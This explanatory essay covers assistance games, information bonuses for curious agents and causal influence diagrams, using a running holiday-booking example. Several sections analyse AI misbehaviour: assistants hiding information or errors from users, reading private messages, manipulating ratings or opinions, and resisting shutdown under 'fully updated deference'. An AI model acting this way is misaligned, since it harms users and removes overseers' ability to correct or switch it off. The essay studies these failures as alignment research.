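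Some knowledge-seeking agents are rewarded for noise as if it were knowledge. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent with no outside reward, whose only goal was to explore its world. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical agents, includes two surprise-seeking versions. If P is the probability that the agent gave to an observation, Square-KSA receives a reward of −P and Shannon-KSA receives −log P. Shannon-KSA's reward has no upper limit as P approaches zero, so it finds very rare events extremely attractive.

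Both agents explore well in a deterministic world, where an observation can be improbable only because the agent does not yet know which world it is in. Random noise also produces improbable observations, but ones from which the agent learns nothing. Every picture on a detuned television is improbable, so the agents can earn reward from watching it forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports the same weakness in what it calls entropy-seeking agents.

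Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proposed KL-KSA, an agent rewarded only for reducing the entropy of its belief about which world it is in. They proved that it does not treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could never escape. In a grid world with one tile that produced random observations, surprise-seeking agents got stuck on that tile, while KL-KSA explored normally.

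Rewarding predictability can cause the opposite failure. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give the example of an agent that is rewarded for predicting its next observation and sits in front of a blank wall forever. They note that avoiding surprise can be sensible where unpredictable places are dangerous, such as an icy cliff edge, but it discourages exploration where such places are safe.

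The term "prediction reward" doesn't specify what the agent has to predict, and its incentives depend on that. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) uses rewards for correct predictions as a stand-in for information gain and bounds the resulting error. A holiday program that earned reward for naming her luggage colour correctly would have a reason to ask her, since asking raises its chance of being right from 25% to 100%. If it earned reward for predicting her next click, it would have a reason to show her pages that give her little choice.

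All three objectives can therefore affect how the program treats her, even though the program cannot change θ. Suppose there is also a grand hotel worth 11 to her regardless of her taste, and the program decides which listings she sees. She clicks on the listing she likes best and gets it.

| Listings shown | Average worth to her | Information gain (bits) | Expected surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
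| Grand hotel, cottage and resort | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Cottage and resort | 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Two identical cottages | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| One cottage | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that maximises her reward shows her the grand hotel. If it also receives an information bonus and β is above about 1.03, it hides the hotel, because everyone would choose it and the choice would reveal nothing about her. An assistant rewarded only for surprise shows two identical cottages, because she can only pick between them at random. An assistant rewarded only for predictability scores the same with a page showing one cottage as with a page showing the grand hotel, since it can predict her click in both cases.

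Her behaviour looks more erratic when the page shows identical cottages and simpler when it shows only one, but her preferences don't change. So behaviour alone is weak evidence that an assistant has unsettled or simplified someone's preferences.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) uses simulated driving to test an autonomous car that deliberately interacts with a human driver in ways that reveal the driver's goals. The information gained this way gave the driver a better experience than passive observation did. The method assumes the driver does not adapt to the car.

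The identical cottages also have a counterpart in real robots that learn what a person wants by showing her two possible movements and asking which she prefers. A popular method called *volume removal* chooses the pair expected to rule out the most hypotheses about her reward function. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) proves that two identical movements get the highest possible score under this method. The score equals one minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which is Square-KSA's expected reward plus a constant. The method works in practice because the search usually returns other pairs, but these are often still hard to tell apart. For example, it might ask a person whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

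### When a bonus is harmless or useful

Many learning algorithms don't account for the value of information, and Lidayan and colleagues give this as a reason why bonuses for novelty and learning are popular. A bonus can correct for this omission if it is large where information is useful and small elsewhere. Wan and colleagues give another reason to use a bonus when training on conversations. If most users in the training data are of one type, a model can score well by treating everyone as that type and never learn what the others want. A reward for identifying the user's type encourages the model to find out what each user wants.

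A bonus called *potential-based shaping* can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The designer picks a score φ for each belief and adds γφ(b′) − φ(b) to the reward at each step, where b and b′ are the beliefs before and after the step and γ is the discount factor. Wan and colleagues cite a 2013 theorem that this shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the state is the agent's belief.

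The luggage question shows why. Let φ(b) = −βH(b) and γ = 0.9, so that each step gives a bonus of β(H(b) − γH(b′)). If the program asks, its 2 bits of uncertainty disappear and it receives 2β at once. If it never asks, it receives β(2 − 1.8) = 0.2β at every step, which also adds up to 2β after discounting. Since the total bonus is the same either way, the program does not ask, because asking carries a penalty of 1.

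Leaving out γ gives the ordinary information bonus, which doesn't reward staying uncertain, and the program asks once β exceeds 0.5. Ending the conversation after a few turns brings back some of this incentive to ask, because it cuts off the small rewards for staying uncertain. The designer can correct for that by giving the rest of those rewards at the end.

Lidayan and colleagues extended the idea to scores that depend on everything the agent has experienced. They proved that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cannot end up with a policy that sacrifices real reward to earn more bonus, provided the score never falls and has an upper limit. The number of different places visited so far is one such score.

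A bonus can also make up for a short planning horizon, though crudely. The holiday program from the previous section looked only one question ahead, so it would not ask either of two questions with 60% accurate answers, although the pair was worth 0.48 to her. If each question carried a penalty of 0.1, a β of about 3.6 would make the program ask the first. But if a luggage question with the same penalty were also available, it would score 7.1 at that β, and the program would ask it first.

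*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* points out that information with no present use might become useful in a later task. If the holiday program will later help her buy a suitcase, knowing her favourite colour already has some value. A designer who can name such tasks can include them in the person's reward, so that the value of information covers them. A general bonus for information makes more sense when nobody can list the later tasks.

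Some designs apply the bonus only part of the time. BayesExp, an agent in *AIXIjs*, normally maximises reward but explores for a while whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold. This threshold still does not distinguish useful information from useless information. With a threshold of 1 bit, the holiday program would ask about luggage (2 bits) but not about quiet or company (0.97 bits).

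A reward-maximising agent with a poor prior may stop exploring too early, and BayesExp is meant to correct this. An information bonus may not correct it, however, because the agent calculates the information gain from the same prior. If the program is 99% sure that she wants quiet, a reliable answer is worth only 0.1 and has an expected information gain of only 0.08 bits. If asking lowers the reward by 1, the program would ask only if β exceeded about 11.

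*Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) tests an information bonus in a setting close to an assistance game. A person and a robot clear objects from a shared workspace, and only the person knows which objects she prefers to handle. The robot maximises expected team reward plus a bonus for reaching situations where her next action could be especially informative. The bonus switches off once the leading hypotheses about her preferences predict the same action.

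In 100 simulated configurations, the robot with the bonus did worse at the start, sometimes because it waited instead of clearing objects. Over the whole set, it did not do significantly better than the same robot without it. In a pilot study with five people, teams whose robot had the bonus earned 86% of the possible reward in the final round, compared with 72% without it. Zhao and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance because the study had so few people.

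### Choosing questions that matter

Robots that learn from preferences often use information gain to choose questions but don't add it to the task reward. Bıyık and colleagues chose questions by information gain instead of volume removal, so that the robot would avoid questions a person could answer only by guessing. In four simulated tasks, each with 100 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot learned faster than with volume removal and the simulated person gave fewer wrong answers.

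They then tested the method with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen them. People rated the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the movements the robot learned from those questions. In these tests, θ contained only weights on features the designers had selected for the task, so the robot could not ask about details like luggage colours.

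Under the same work's stopping rule, the robot stops asking once every question's cost exceeds its information gain. The proof uses the chain rule and the fact that, on average, a question adds less information after others have been answered. Value of information does not always diminish this way, as the pair of 60% questions shows.

However, the proof compares stopping only with asking a list of questions fixed in advance. An assistant that decides after each answer whether to ask again can sometimes do better by continuing. Suppose the holiday program is 90% sure that the user wants quiet, each answer is 90% accurate with independent errors, and each question carries a penalty equivalent to 0.22 bits. One answer supplies 0.21 bits, so under the rule the program stops. But if it asks, there is an 18% chance that she says "company", which would make the two tastes equally likely. A second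 answer would then supply 0.53 bits. Asking once, and again only if she says "company", yields an average net gain of about 0.05 bits.

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) proposed seeking information about which behavior is best, rather than about the whole reward function. In their example, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person and can ask her to rate each of four foods. Only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A robot trying to learn her whole reward function would ask about all four.

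The method, known as IDRL, repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw possible reward functions from the current belief and find a good policy for each, which gives a set of policies that could be best.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that supplies the most information about that difference.
4. Update the belief with the answer.

In the holiday example, the luggage question would score zero because her answer gives no information about the difference between the cottage and the resort.

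In two simulated tasks, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, using 20 ratings of short clips of movement. The table shows regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, so lower is better.

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, possible policies found only once | 7.6 | 12 |
| Information gain about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
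| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |

Choosing questions for information gain about the whole reward function did no better here than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over parts of the corridor that did not affect which policy was best. IDRL found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall.

In a driving task, however, IDRL did only slightly better than ordinary information gain, and in a few of the standard movement tasks it did worse than asking random questions. It also took about 40 hours to run in the corridor tasks, while the simpler methods took two or three. Lindner and colleagues note that it might be a poor way to learn a reward function for use in other environments. All the feedback in these experiments was simulated.

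A newer approach keeps ordinary information gain but changes the robot's starting belief. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot first learns from demonstrations in which a person attended to some features of a task and neglected others. It keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to and treats the importance of the neglected ones as unknown. If a language model judges a feature irrelevant, the robot sets that feature's weight close to zero. In the holiday example, the robot would assume from the start that luggage colour does not matter, so it would gain almost no information by asking about it.

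In simulations of a robot arm carrying kitchen objects, this starting belief improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% on average after five questions, compared with standard active preference learning. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. Part of the gain came from suppressing irrelevant features, and much of the rest seems to have come from discarding misleading beliefs about the neglected features.

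In a study with 12 people, both the new starting belief and a short explanation of what the robot was unsure about improved learning, and the two worked better together. The explanations also made questions easier to answer, although participants did not significantly prefer the versions that had them. The robot was told which features had been neglected, so the study did not test whether it could identify them itself.

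### Would a curious AI keep people?

In 2023 Elon Musk proposed making a very powerful AI safe by making it curious. His company xAI would build a system that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible, and he expected it to favour humanity because people are "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the system, which raises the question of whose morality to use. His proposal drops the person's reward from the objective at the start of this section and keeps only the bonus. The limit on her loss no longer applies, because it relied on the assistant weighing her reward against the bonus.

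In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity is rarely good for the flies. He argued that a curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might study people more efficiently by scanning them and running simulations. Even if happy people interested it for a while, it would eventually learn enough about them and move on.

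That last objection follows from the entropy bound, because if there is a fixed, finite amount to learn about people, the reward for learning it is fixed and finite too. Alexander's other examples correspond to different definitions of curiosity. An AI drawn to complexity might replace people with random noise, which is more complex than they are. This is the same problem as the surprise-seeking agent with its television. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might empty the solar system to leave nothing uncertain, which resembles the blank wall example.

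He also doubted that anyone could train an AI to have exactly the intended kind of curiosity. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals can produce that behaviour. An AI that follows orders could be told to be curious and then to stop, whereas one built only to be curious might not stop.

People were still discussing Musk's plan in 2025, by then usually calling it "truth-seeking". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticised it in a book that year and again in an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They argue that nobody knows how to give an AI precise desires, and that an AI that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths and it would have better uses for the resources that keep them alive.

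They cite an incident with xAI's chatbot Grok as evidence for the first point. After being told not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that changing the instructions did not fix the problem, and he appeared to think training new versions on cleaner data would. The incident shows that an instruction to seek the truth can fail to produce the intended behaviour, but it is little evidence about how a system that really valued truth would treat people.

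For Musk's argument to succeed, the AI's measure of interest would have to rank living people above noise, simulations and anything else the AI could make with the same resources. It would have to keep ranking them first even after the AI had studied them for a long time, and rank people who are free and well above people who are captive or suffering. Developers would also need a training method that reliably produced this measure rather than a close substitute. Such a measure would already contain much of what people value about their own lives, so it would be nearly as hard to specify as the morality that Musk hoped to avoid programming.

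## What an assistance game guarantees when preferences are fixed

If nothing an assistant does can alter θ, then almost by definition it has no reason to try. A designer also needs to know what else the assistant could influence to get more reward, such as what the person sees, what she believes or whether she can switch it off. The designer can check this quickly with a causal diagram.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

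A *causal influence diagram* has a node for each quantity in a decision problem, and its arrows run from causes to effects. Squares mark decisions and diamonds mark utility, the quantity the decision-maker wants to maximise. An arrow from a quantity to a decision means the decision-maker sees that quantity before choosing.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to separate two kinds of interest an agent can have in a quantity X. X has *value of information* if the agent could expect more utility by seeing X before it decides. This turns Howard's idea into a yes-or-no question. The designer adds an arrow from X to the decision and checks whether the agent could still learn anything about its utility from X, given its decision and everything else it sees. In the holiday case, θ passes this test, but the user's favourite luggage colour fails because no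 chain of arrows connects it to how good the holiday is.

There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if the agent would use its decision to influence X as a means to utility. The definition relies on a thought experiment. The agent follows an optimal policy, but X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. If this changes the expected utility, the agent's influence on X matters to it:

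E[U with X as it would be under d | what the agent sees] ≠ E[U | what the agent sees]

The incentive exists if this holds for every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. If there is such a chain, some choice of numbers will create the incentive, so the designer still has to check whether the actual numbers do.

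Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks on, so the system may gain by changing her opinions. It might stir up strong emotions, for instance, if that made her clicks easier to predict. One remedy is to train a separate model on her original opinions and reward the system for the clicks that model predicts. Her later opinions then don't affect the reward.

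The chain has to start at the agent's decision. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that an older definition lacked this requirement. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way of doing so.

### The assistance game as a diagram

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the assistance game in this way. For the holiday program, the main arrows are:

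- from θ to her answer, and from θ to her reward
- from the program's question to her answer, and to the effort of answering, which lowers her reward
- from her answer to the program's booking, since the program sees the answer first
- from the booking to her reward

No arrow leads into θ, so the program's actions cannot affect the reward by changing θ, and there is no control incentive on θ.

In an assistance game, the reward depends directly on θ and on what happens, not on her feedback. The assistant never sees the reward and may not know how well it did even at the end. In *reward modelling*, a common alternative, a person's feedback trains a model that then produces the reward. A holiday program trained this way could raise its score by persuading her to give five stars to a bad cottage.

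This guarantee depends entirely on the missing arrow. In the earlier example, booking without knowing θ earned 6 on average, and knowing θ raised that to 10. Setting θ to "quiet" and booking the cottage would also earn 10. Under the game's scoring, changing her taste would therefore be worth exactly as much as learning it, and the program leaves her taste alone only because it cannot change it.

An information bonus doesn't add an arrow into θ either, so with fixed preferences, neither design gives the assistant a reason to unsettle or simplify them. The bonus does add a second path from her answer to the assistant's score, one that bypasses the booking.

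In the diagram, the assistant is still free to influence everything else between its actions and the user's reward, including what she sees and does. The tests cover only a single decision, although a whole policy can count as one, and they don't measure how strong an incentive is. They also depend on the designer having drawn the right arrows. If photographs of empty beaches make the user want solitude, the diagram needs an arrow from the assistant's actions to θ, and the guarantee no longer applies.

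### Hiding things from the person

In the original game, both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, dropped this assumption and asked whether an assistant that shares the person's goal would ever keep information from her. They define an action as *interfering* with her observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but given her a more informative signal.

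The assistant often has a reason to reveal more. In one example, it installs software, which works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without an error log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on. An assistant trained on human approval can instead have an incentive to hide errors so that its work looks better.

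Emmons and colleagues proved that if the assistant knows nothing the person doesn't, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference. They then found three situations in which interference can help.

The assistant may know something that it can't tell the person it is helping. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If it can't send her a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal on its own destroys information, but if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, because everything on it works. Interference is never necessary when both players play optimally, if we judge it by whole policies instead of single actions. This extends Good's theorem from one decision-maker to a team. If the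 assistant can send messages freely, it doesn't need to remove anything.

An assistant may also use a false observation to find out what someone wants. Suppose, for example, that a person is choosing between two computers for a job. Both are built for ordinary processing, but the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine. Her choice shows whether she prefers graphics machines, which the assistant needs to know because it will schedule a later job on its own. She could reveal her preference without being misled if she and the assistant agreed on a code in which picking the first computer means "graphics", but people are unlikely to do that. If she and the assistant can talk, the best solution doesn't require a code or a false observation.

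The holiday program can have a similar incentive. In the previous section, an information bonus led it to hide a grand hotel worth 11, so that her choice between the cottage and the resort would reveal her taste. Without any bonus, it would do the same if it also had to book her a second holiday, with no grand hotel available. Hiding the hotel loses her 1 now, but knowing her taste gains her 4 on the second holiday. If answering a question about her taste lost her less than 1, the program would ask her instead, so here too an easy way to ask removes the reason to hide the hotel.

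The remaining incentive comes from human error, and talking doesn't remove it. Researchers often model people as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to e^(β × expected reward). The larger β is, the more reliably they pick the best option. They make most of their mistakes when two options are close in value.

Suppose a person has to pick one of two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she values that one at 4, the average. The expected rewards work out as follows:

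| β | Full manual | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| No mistakes | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With β = 1, a reader of the manual picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the gap is 1 and almost never when it is 7. A reader of the summary is wrong about 2% of the time in either case, which does less damage overall. The summary is better whenever β is above about 0.774. In this example, interference is needed only above that level, although one might expect the need to fade as people become more rational. Emmons and colleagues also proved that for every β there is some game in which the best assistant interferes, even if neither player has private information about the world.

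Withholding the manual simplifies the person's decision without changing her preferences. Whether this helps her depends on the assistant's model of her errors. An assistant that assumes β is 1 gives her the summary instead of the manual, but if her β is really 0.5, she does about 0.19 worse than if she had read the manual.

In a simulation with five products, the assistant could hide some of them before the person chose. Each product had two equally important qualities. The person could see one, and for some products only the assistant could see the other. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which made the choice for her. When she always picked the product that looked best to her and the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the reward. The more private information the assistant had, the more worthwhile it was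 to hide products, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also meant not using what she knew about it.

All of this interference is benign in the sense that it raises the person's expected reward, because the assistants studied share her goal exactly and play optimally. She can also avoid false beliefs about the world if she knows the assistant's policy, which is why Emmons and colleagues call it interference rather than deception. Real users seldom know the policy, and an assistant with slightly wrong goals could hide things for worse reasons while looking much the same from outside.

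### Learning by harmful means

An assistant that gains from knowing θ may gain most from methods that hurt the person. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an extreme example in Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets its programmers correct it or shut it down. Trying to make an AI corrigible by making it uncertain about its goal, and telling it that the right goal depends on something about its programmers, could fail. The programmers are physical objects, and a sufficiently advanced AI could learn more by taking them apart than by talking to them. It would then update its beliefs on what it found and pursue the resulting goal without them.

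In an assistance game, however, harm to the person lowers the reward the assistant is trying to increase. A reader commenting below the Arbital entry makes a version of this reply. The reader asks whether an AI would still dissect anyone if it thought most possible goals made most outcomes terrible, and suggests that such an AI would take only baby steps until it knew more.

The reply works only if the assistant's prior includes the harm. Suppose the holiday program could learn the user's taste for certain by reading all her private messages. Compared with booking without knowing her taste, reading them is worth 4 before subtracting any harm, and asking her is worth 3 after subtracting the bother of answering. The program reads the messages only if the expected harm is less than 1. If its prior gives a 5% chance that she would mind as much as losing 100, the expected harm is 5 and it asks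 instead. If its prior gives no chance that she would mind, it reads them.

Almost any reasonable prior will include people's wish to stay alive, so the program would dissect someone only if its designer had made a bizarre mistake. Smaller harms, such as loss of privacy or a week of tedious tests, are easier to forget. High stakes make the problem worse because the program will accept expected harm up to the value of what it learns, so a decision worth a million times as much can justify a million times as much harm.

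An information bonus further raises the limit on the expected harm the program would accept to read her messages. If θ also contained the fifty idle facts from the previous section, her messages would supply about 101 bits. With β = 1, the program would then accept up to about 105 of expected harm, compared with at most 4 in the plain assistance game.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to allow for mistakes in the formula that links its goal to its programmers, and therefore to leave them able to correct it. A better prior would not achieve this, because an AI that treats a possible mistake as one more uncertainty to average over will still act on the average.

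### When there is nothing left to learn

Uncertainty about θ gives an assistant a reason to let the person overrule it. Suppose the holiday program is about to make a booking at the cottage that it can't cancel later. The booking is worth 10 to her if she wants quiet and −10 if she wants company, and p is the program's probability that she wants quiet. Booking at once is worth 20p − 10 on average. The program can instead announce the booking and let her switch it off. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, this is worth 10(p − e). Letting her decide is therefore better as long as

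1 − p > e

The program defers to her when it is more likely to be wrong than she is. With p = 0.6 and e = 0.05, letting her decide is worth 5.5 and booking at once is worth 2. With p = 0.99 and the same e, letting her decide is worth 9.4 and booking at once is worth 9.8, so the program books without giving her the chance to stop it.

An assistant that keeps learning will thus lose this reason to defer. Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. An assistant that plans ahead may also resist being switched off before it has finished learning. Suppose the user can plan a week worth 8 by herself if she switches off the holiday program. With p = 0.6, an ordinary booking on the program's best guess is worth 6, so a program that couldn't learn more would accept being switched off. But if it stays on and asks her first, the expected value is 9, so it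 would prefer to stay on even though it is still quite unsure what she wants.

If the program's model of her is right, she is better off too. She can end up worse off if the prior excludes what she wants. Suppose she is tired of the sea and wants the mountains, but θ covers only the seaside tastes "quiet" and "company". Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so no answer will lead the program to consider mountains. It will treat her complaints as evidence for one of the two seaside tastes and eventually make a booking that is worth nothing to her, when she could have had 8 without the program.

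Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its programmers rush to switch it off, the AI might reason that they know better and let them, or it could stay on, find out that their favourite colour is red, and fill the universe with red paperclips.

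In a short exchange with Yudkowsky included in the same post, Stuart Russell replied that such an AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers gave zero probability to everything people actually want. He added that a prior that narrowly missed the truth might still lead to 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably much more than people would achieve by themselves. He also asked what was wrong with an AI that refused to be switched off only so that it could keep watching, if the watching was guaranteed to be harmless.

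Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. The AI can predict that moment and will protect itself until then. He expects any learning rule that people can now write down to settle on values far from human ones. Even a perfect rule, he argued, would produce an AI that did the right thing without being told, which is different from an AI that people could correct. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, thought the dispute depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nothing could fix.

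Yudkowsky is right that uncertainty protects the off switch only while the assistant expects to learn something useful from the person's decision. How much this matters depends on the assistant's prior and its model of how she behaves. If both are accurate, she loses nothing when the assistant stops deferring. If either is badly wrong, the assistant sees the least reason to respect the off switch just when she most needs it. The assistance game alone does not secure the switch in that case, so a designer would have to secure it separately.

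Rewarding information gain does not solve the problem. An assistant with a bonus for information continues to ask questions after the booking is settled, because each answer increases its reward, though with fixed preferences it too eventually runs out of questions. But it can receive an answer without following it. The bonus can even make it less willing to be switched off. With β = 1, a program that hasn't yet asked about luggage expects to gain 2 from the answer and lose 1 for bothering the user, so it would be 1 worse off if it were switched off first.

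### People who are still finding out what they like

A traveller may not know whether she likes crowded resorts until she has stayed in one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person whose preferences are fixed but who learns them by experience. In each round, the person suggests one of several options, a robot decides which option to take, and the person finds out how rewarding it was. The robot sees her suggestions but never the rewards.

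If the person already knew her preferences and made only occasional mistakes, the robot could pick whatever she had suggested most often, and its total expected loss would stay finite however long they continued. The same rule can fail permanently when she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she has had several pleasant weeks in cottages and one unlucky week at a resort, although on average she would enjoy resorts more. If she always suggests whatever has been best so far, she will keep suggesting cottages, the robot will keep booking them, and neither will learn that she would enjoy resorts more. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot using this rule with such a learner can lose reward in every round forever.

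A robot that knows she is learning can do better. It can try every option occasionally, but less often over time, and otherwise follow her most frequent suggestion. If she suggests the option that has done best so far more often than any other, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. In simulations with a slightly different version of the game, the best policies tended to have three phases, in which the robot explored on her behalf, then watched what she chose, and finally settled on the best option.

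A person who learns faster alone may be harder to assist if her suggestions reveal less about her rewards. Suppose someone chooses between two resorts, one good 80% of the time and the other 40%, using a rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*: she repeats her last choice if it went well and switches if it went badly. Alone, she would spend a quarter of her holidays at the worse resort in the long run, and only 70% of her holidays would be good. But if she suggests resorts to a robot that chooses for her, each suggestion reveals whether the last holiday was good. Chan and colleagues proved that, when every outcome is simply good or bad, the robot can use this information to do as well as the best possible learner that saw every reward for itself.

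In the diagram for this game, a chain of arrows runs from the robot's choice to the woman's experience, then to her beliefs about her own tastes, her next suggestion and the later reward. The robot can therefore have a control incentive on her beliefs about her tastes, but not on the tastes themselves. It may send her to a resort partly so that her later suggestions will be better informed. Someone who saw only her bookings would see that she used to always choose cottages and now prefers resorts, but could not tell whether her tastes had changed or she had learned what she already liked.

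### A large test with a fixed goal

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and the assistant build a house together in a world based on the video game Minecraft, a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions that each hold one of ten types of block, including air. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

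Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. The resulting assistant barely helped. Its guesses early in training were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself made it slightly more active, but they warn that such a reward could be dangerous. The game would no longer be an assistance game, and the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. In the diagram, this change creates a control incentive on the person's actions that works against her.

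AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action from what has happened so far, and the search uses these predictions to find actions with a high expected reward. Training makes the predictions of the goal θ more accurate, but the assistant's actions earn no reward for accuracy. The assistant therefore has no reason to make the person easier to predict, except where that helps to build the house.

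The table gives averages for houses that the assistants had not seen in training. The simulated builder in the upper half imitated human players. In the lower half, the builder also planned ahead, which made its speed closer to that of real people.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's block changes | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Imitating builder* | | | |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
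| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| *Imitating and planning builder* | | | |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The two comparison assistants in the lower half were trained in ways that resemble common methods for training language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next piece of code. The other received further training on recordings of an experienced player helping people, which corresponds to *supervised fine-tuning*. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the usual next stage, training on human ratings, because people would struggle to rate single moves in a building game.

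Laidlaw and colleagues then asked sixteen people to build a house alone and with each of three helpers: AssistanceZero, the fine-tuned assistant and an expert human. Participants rated the helpers' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero had learned to dig out a foundation once someone had marked its outline. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the row.

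These results confirm, on a much larger scale than the early experiments, that an assistant can learn what a person wants without a reward for learning. They don't show how it would treat a person whose wishes it could affect, because the plan stayed on each participant's screen throughout and nothing the assistant built could change the house they had been asked to build.

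## When asking changes the answer

A question can reveal a preference that someone already has, or lead them to settle one that was undecided. The formula for the value of a question assumes that asking only reveals preferences. A designer might instead use a rule such as "whatever the user says is right", so that the user's answer sets the assistant's goal. An assistant that can predict which questions lead to goals that are easy to achieve has a reason to ask those questions and avoid the others.

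### Cake or death

*Cake, or death!*, a blog post by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an agent that thinks its goal is equally likely to be maximizing cakes or maximizing deaths. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer first, without penalty, which goal is right.

Without asking, the agent expects 0.5 from a cake and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from three deaths, so it causes the deaths. In a naive design, the agent also uses its present half-and-half goal to score what it would do after asking. If the programmer said "cake", it would make a cake, which scores 0.5. If he said "death", it would cause three deaths, which score 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects without asking, so the agent does not ask.

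A better design scores each outcome by the goal the agent will have by then. Asking is now worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the agent asks. But if the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1. Causing three deaths without asking is still worth 1.5, because only a spoken answer changes the goal under this design, so the agent causes the deaths without asking.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected correctness". For every goal u and every action a,

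E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct) now

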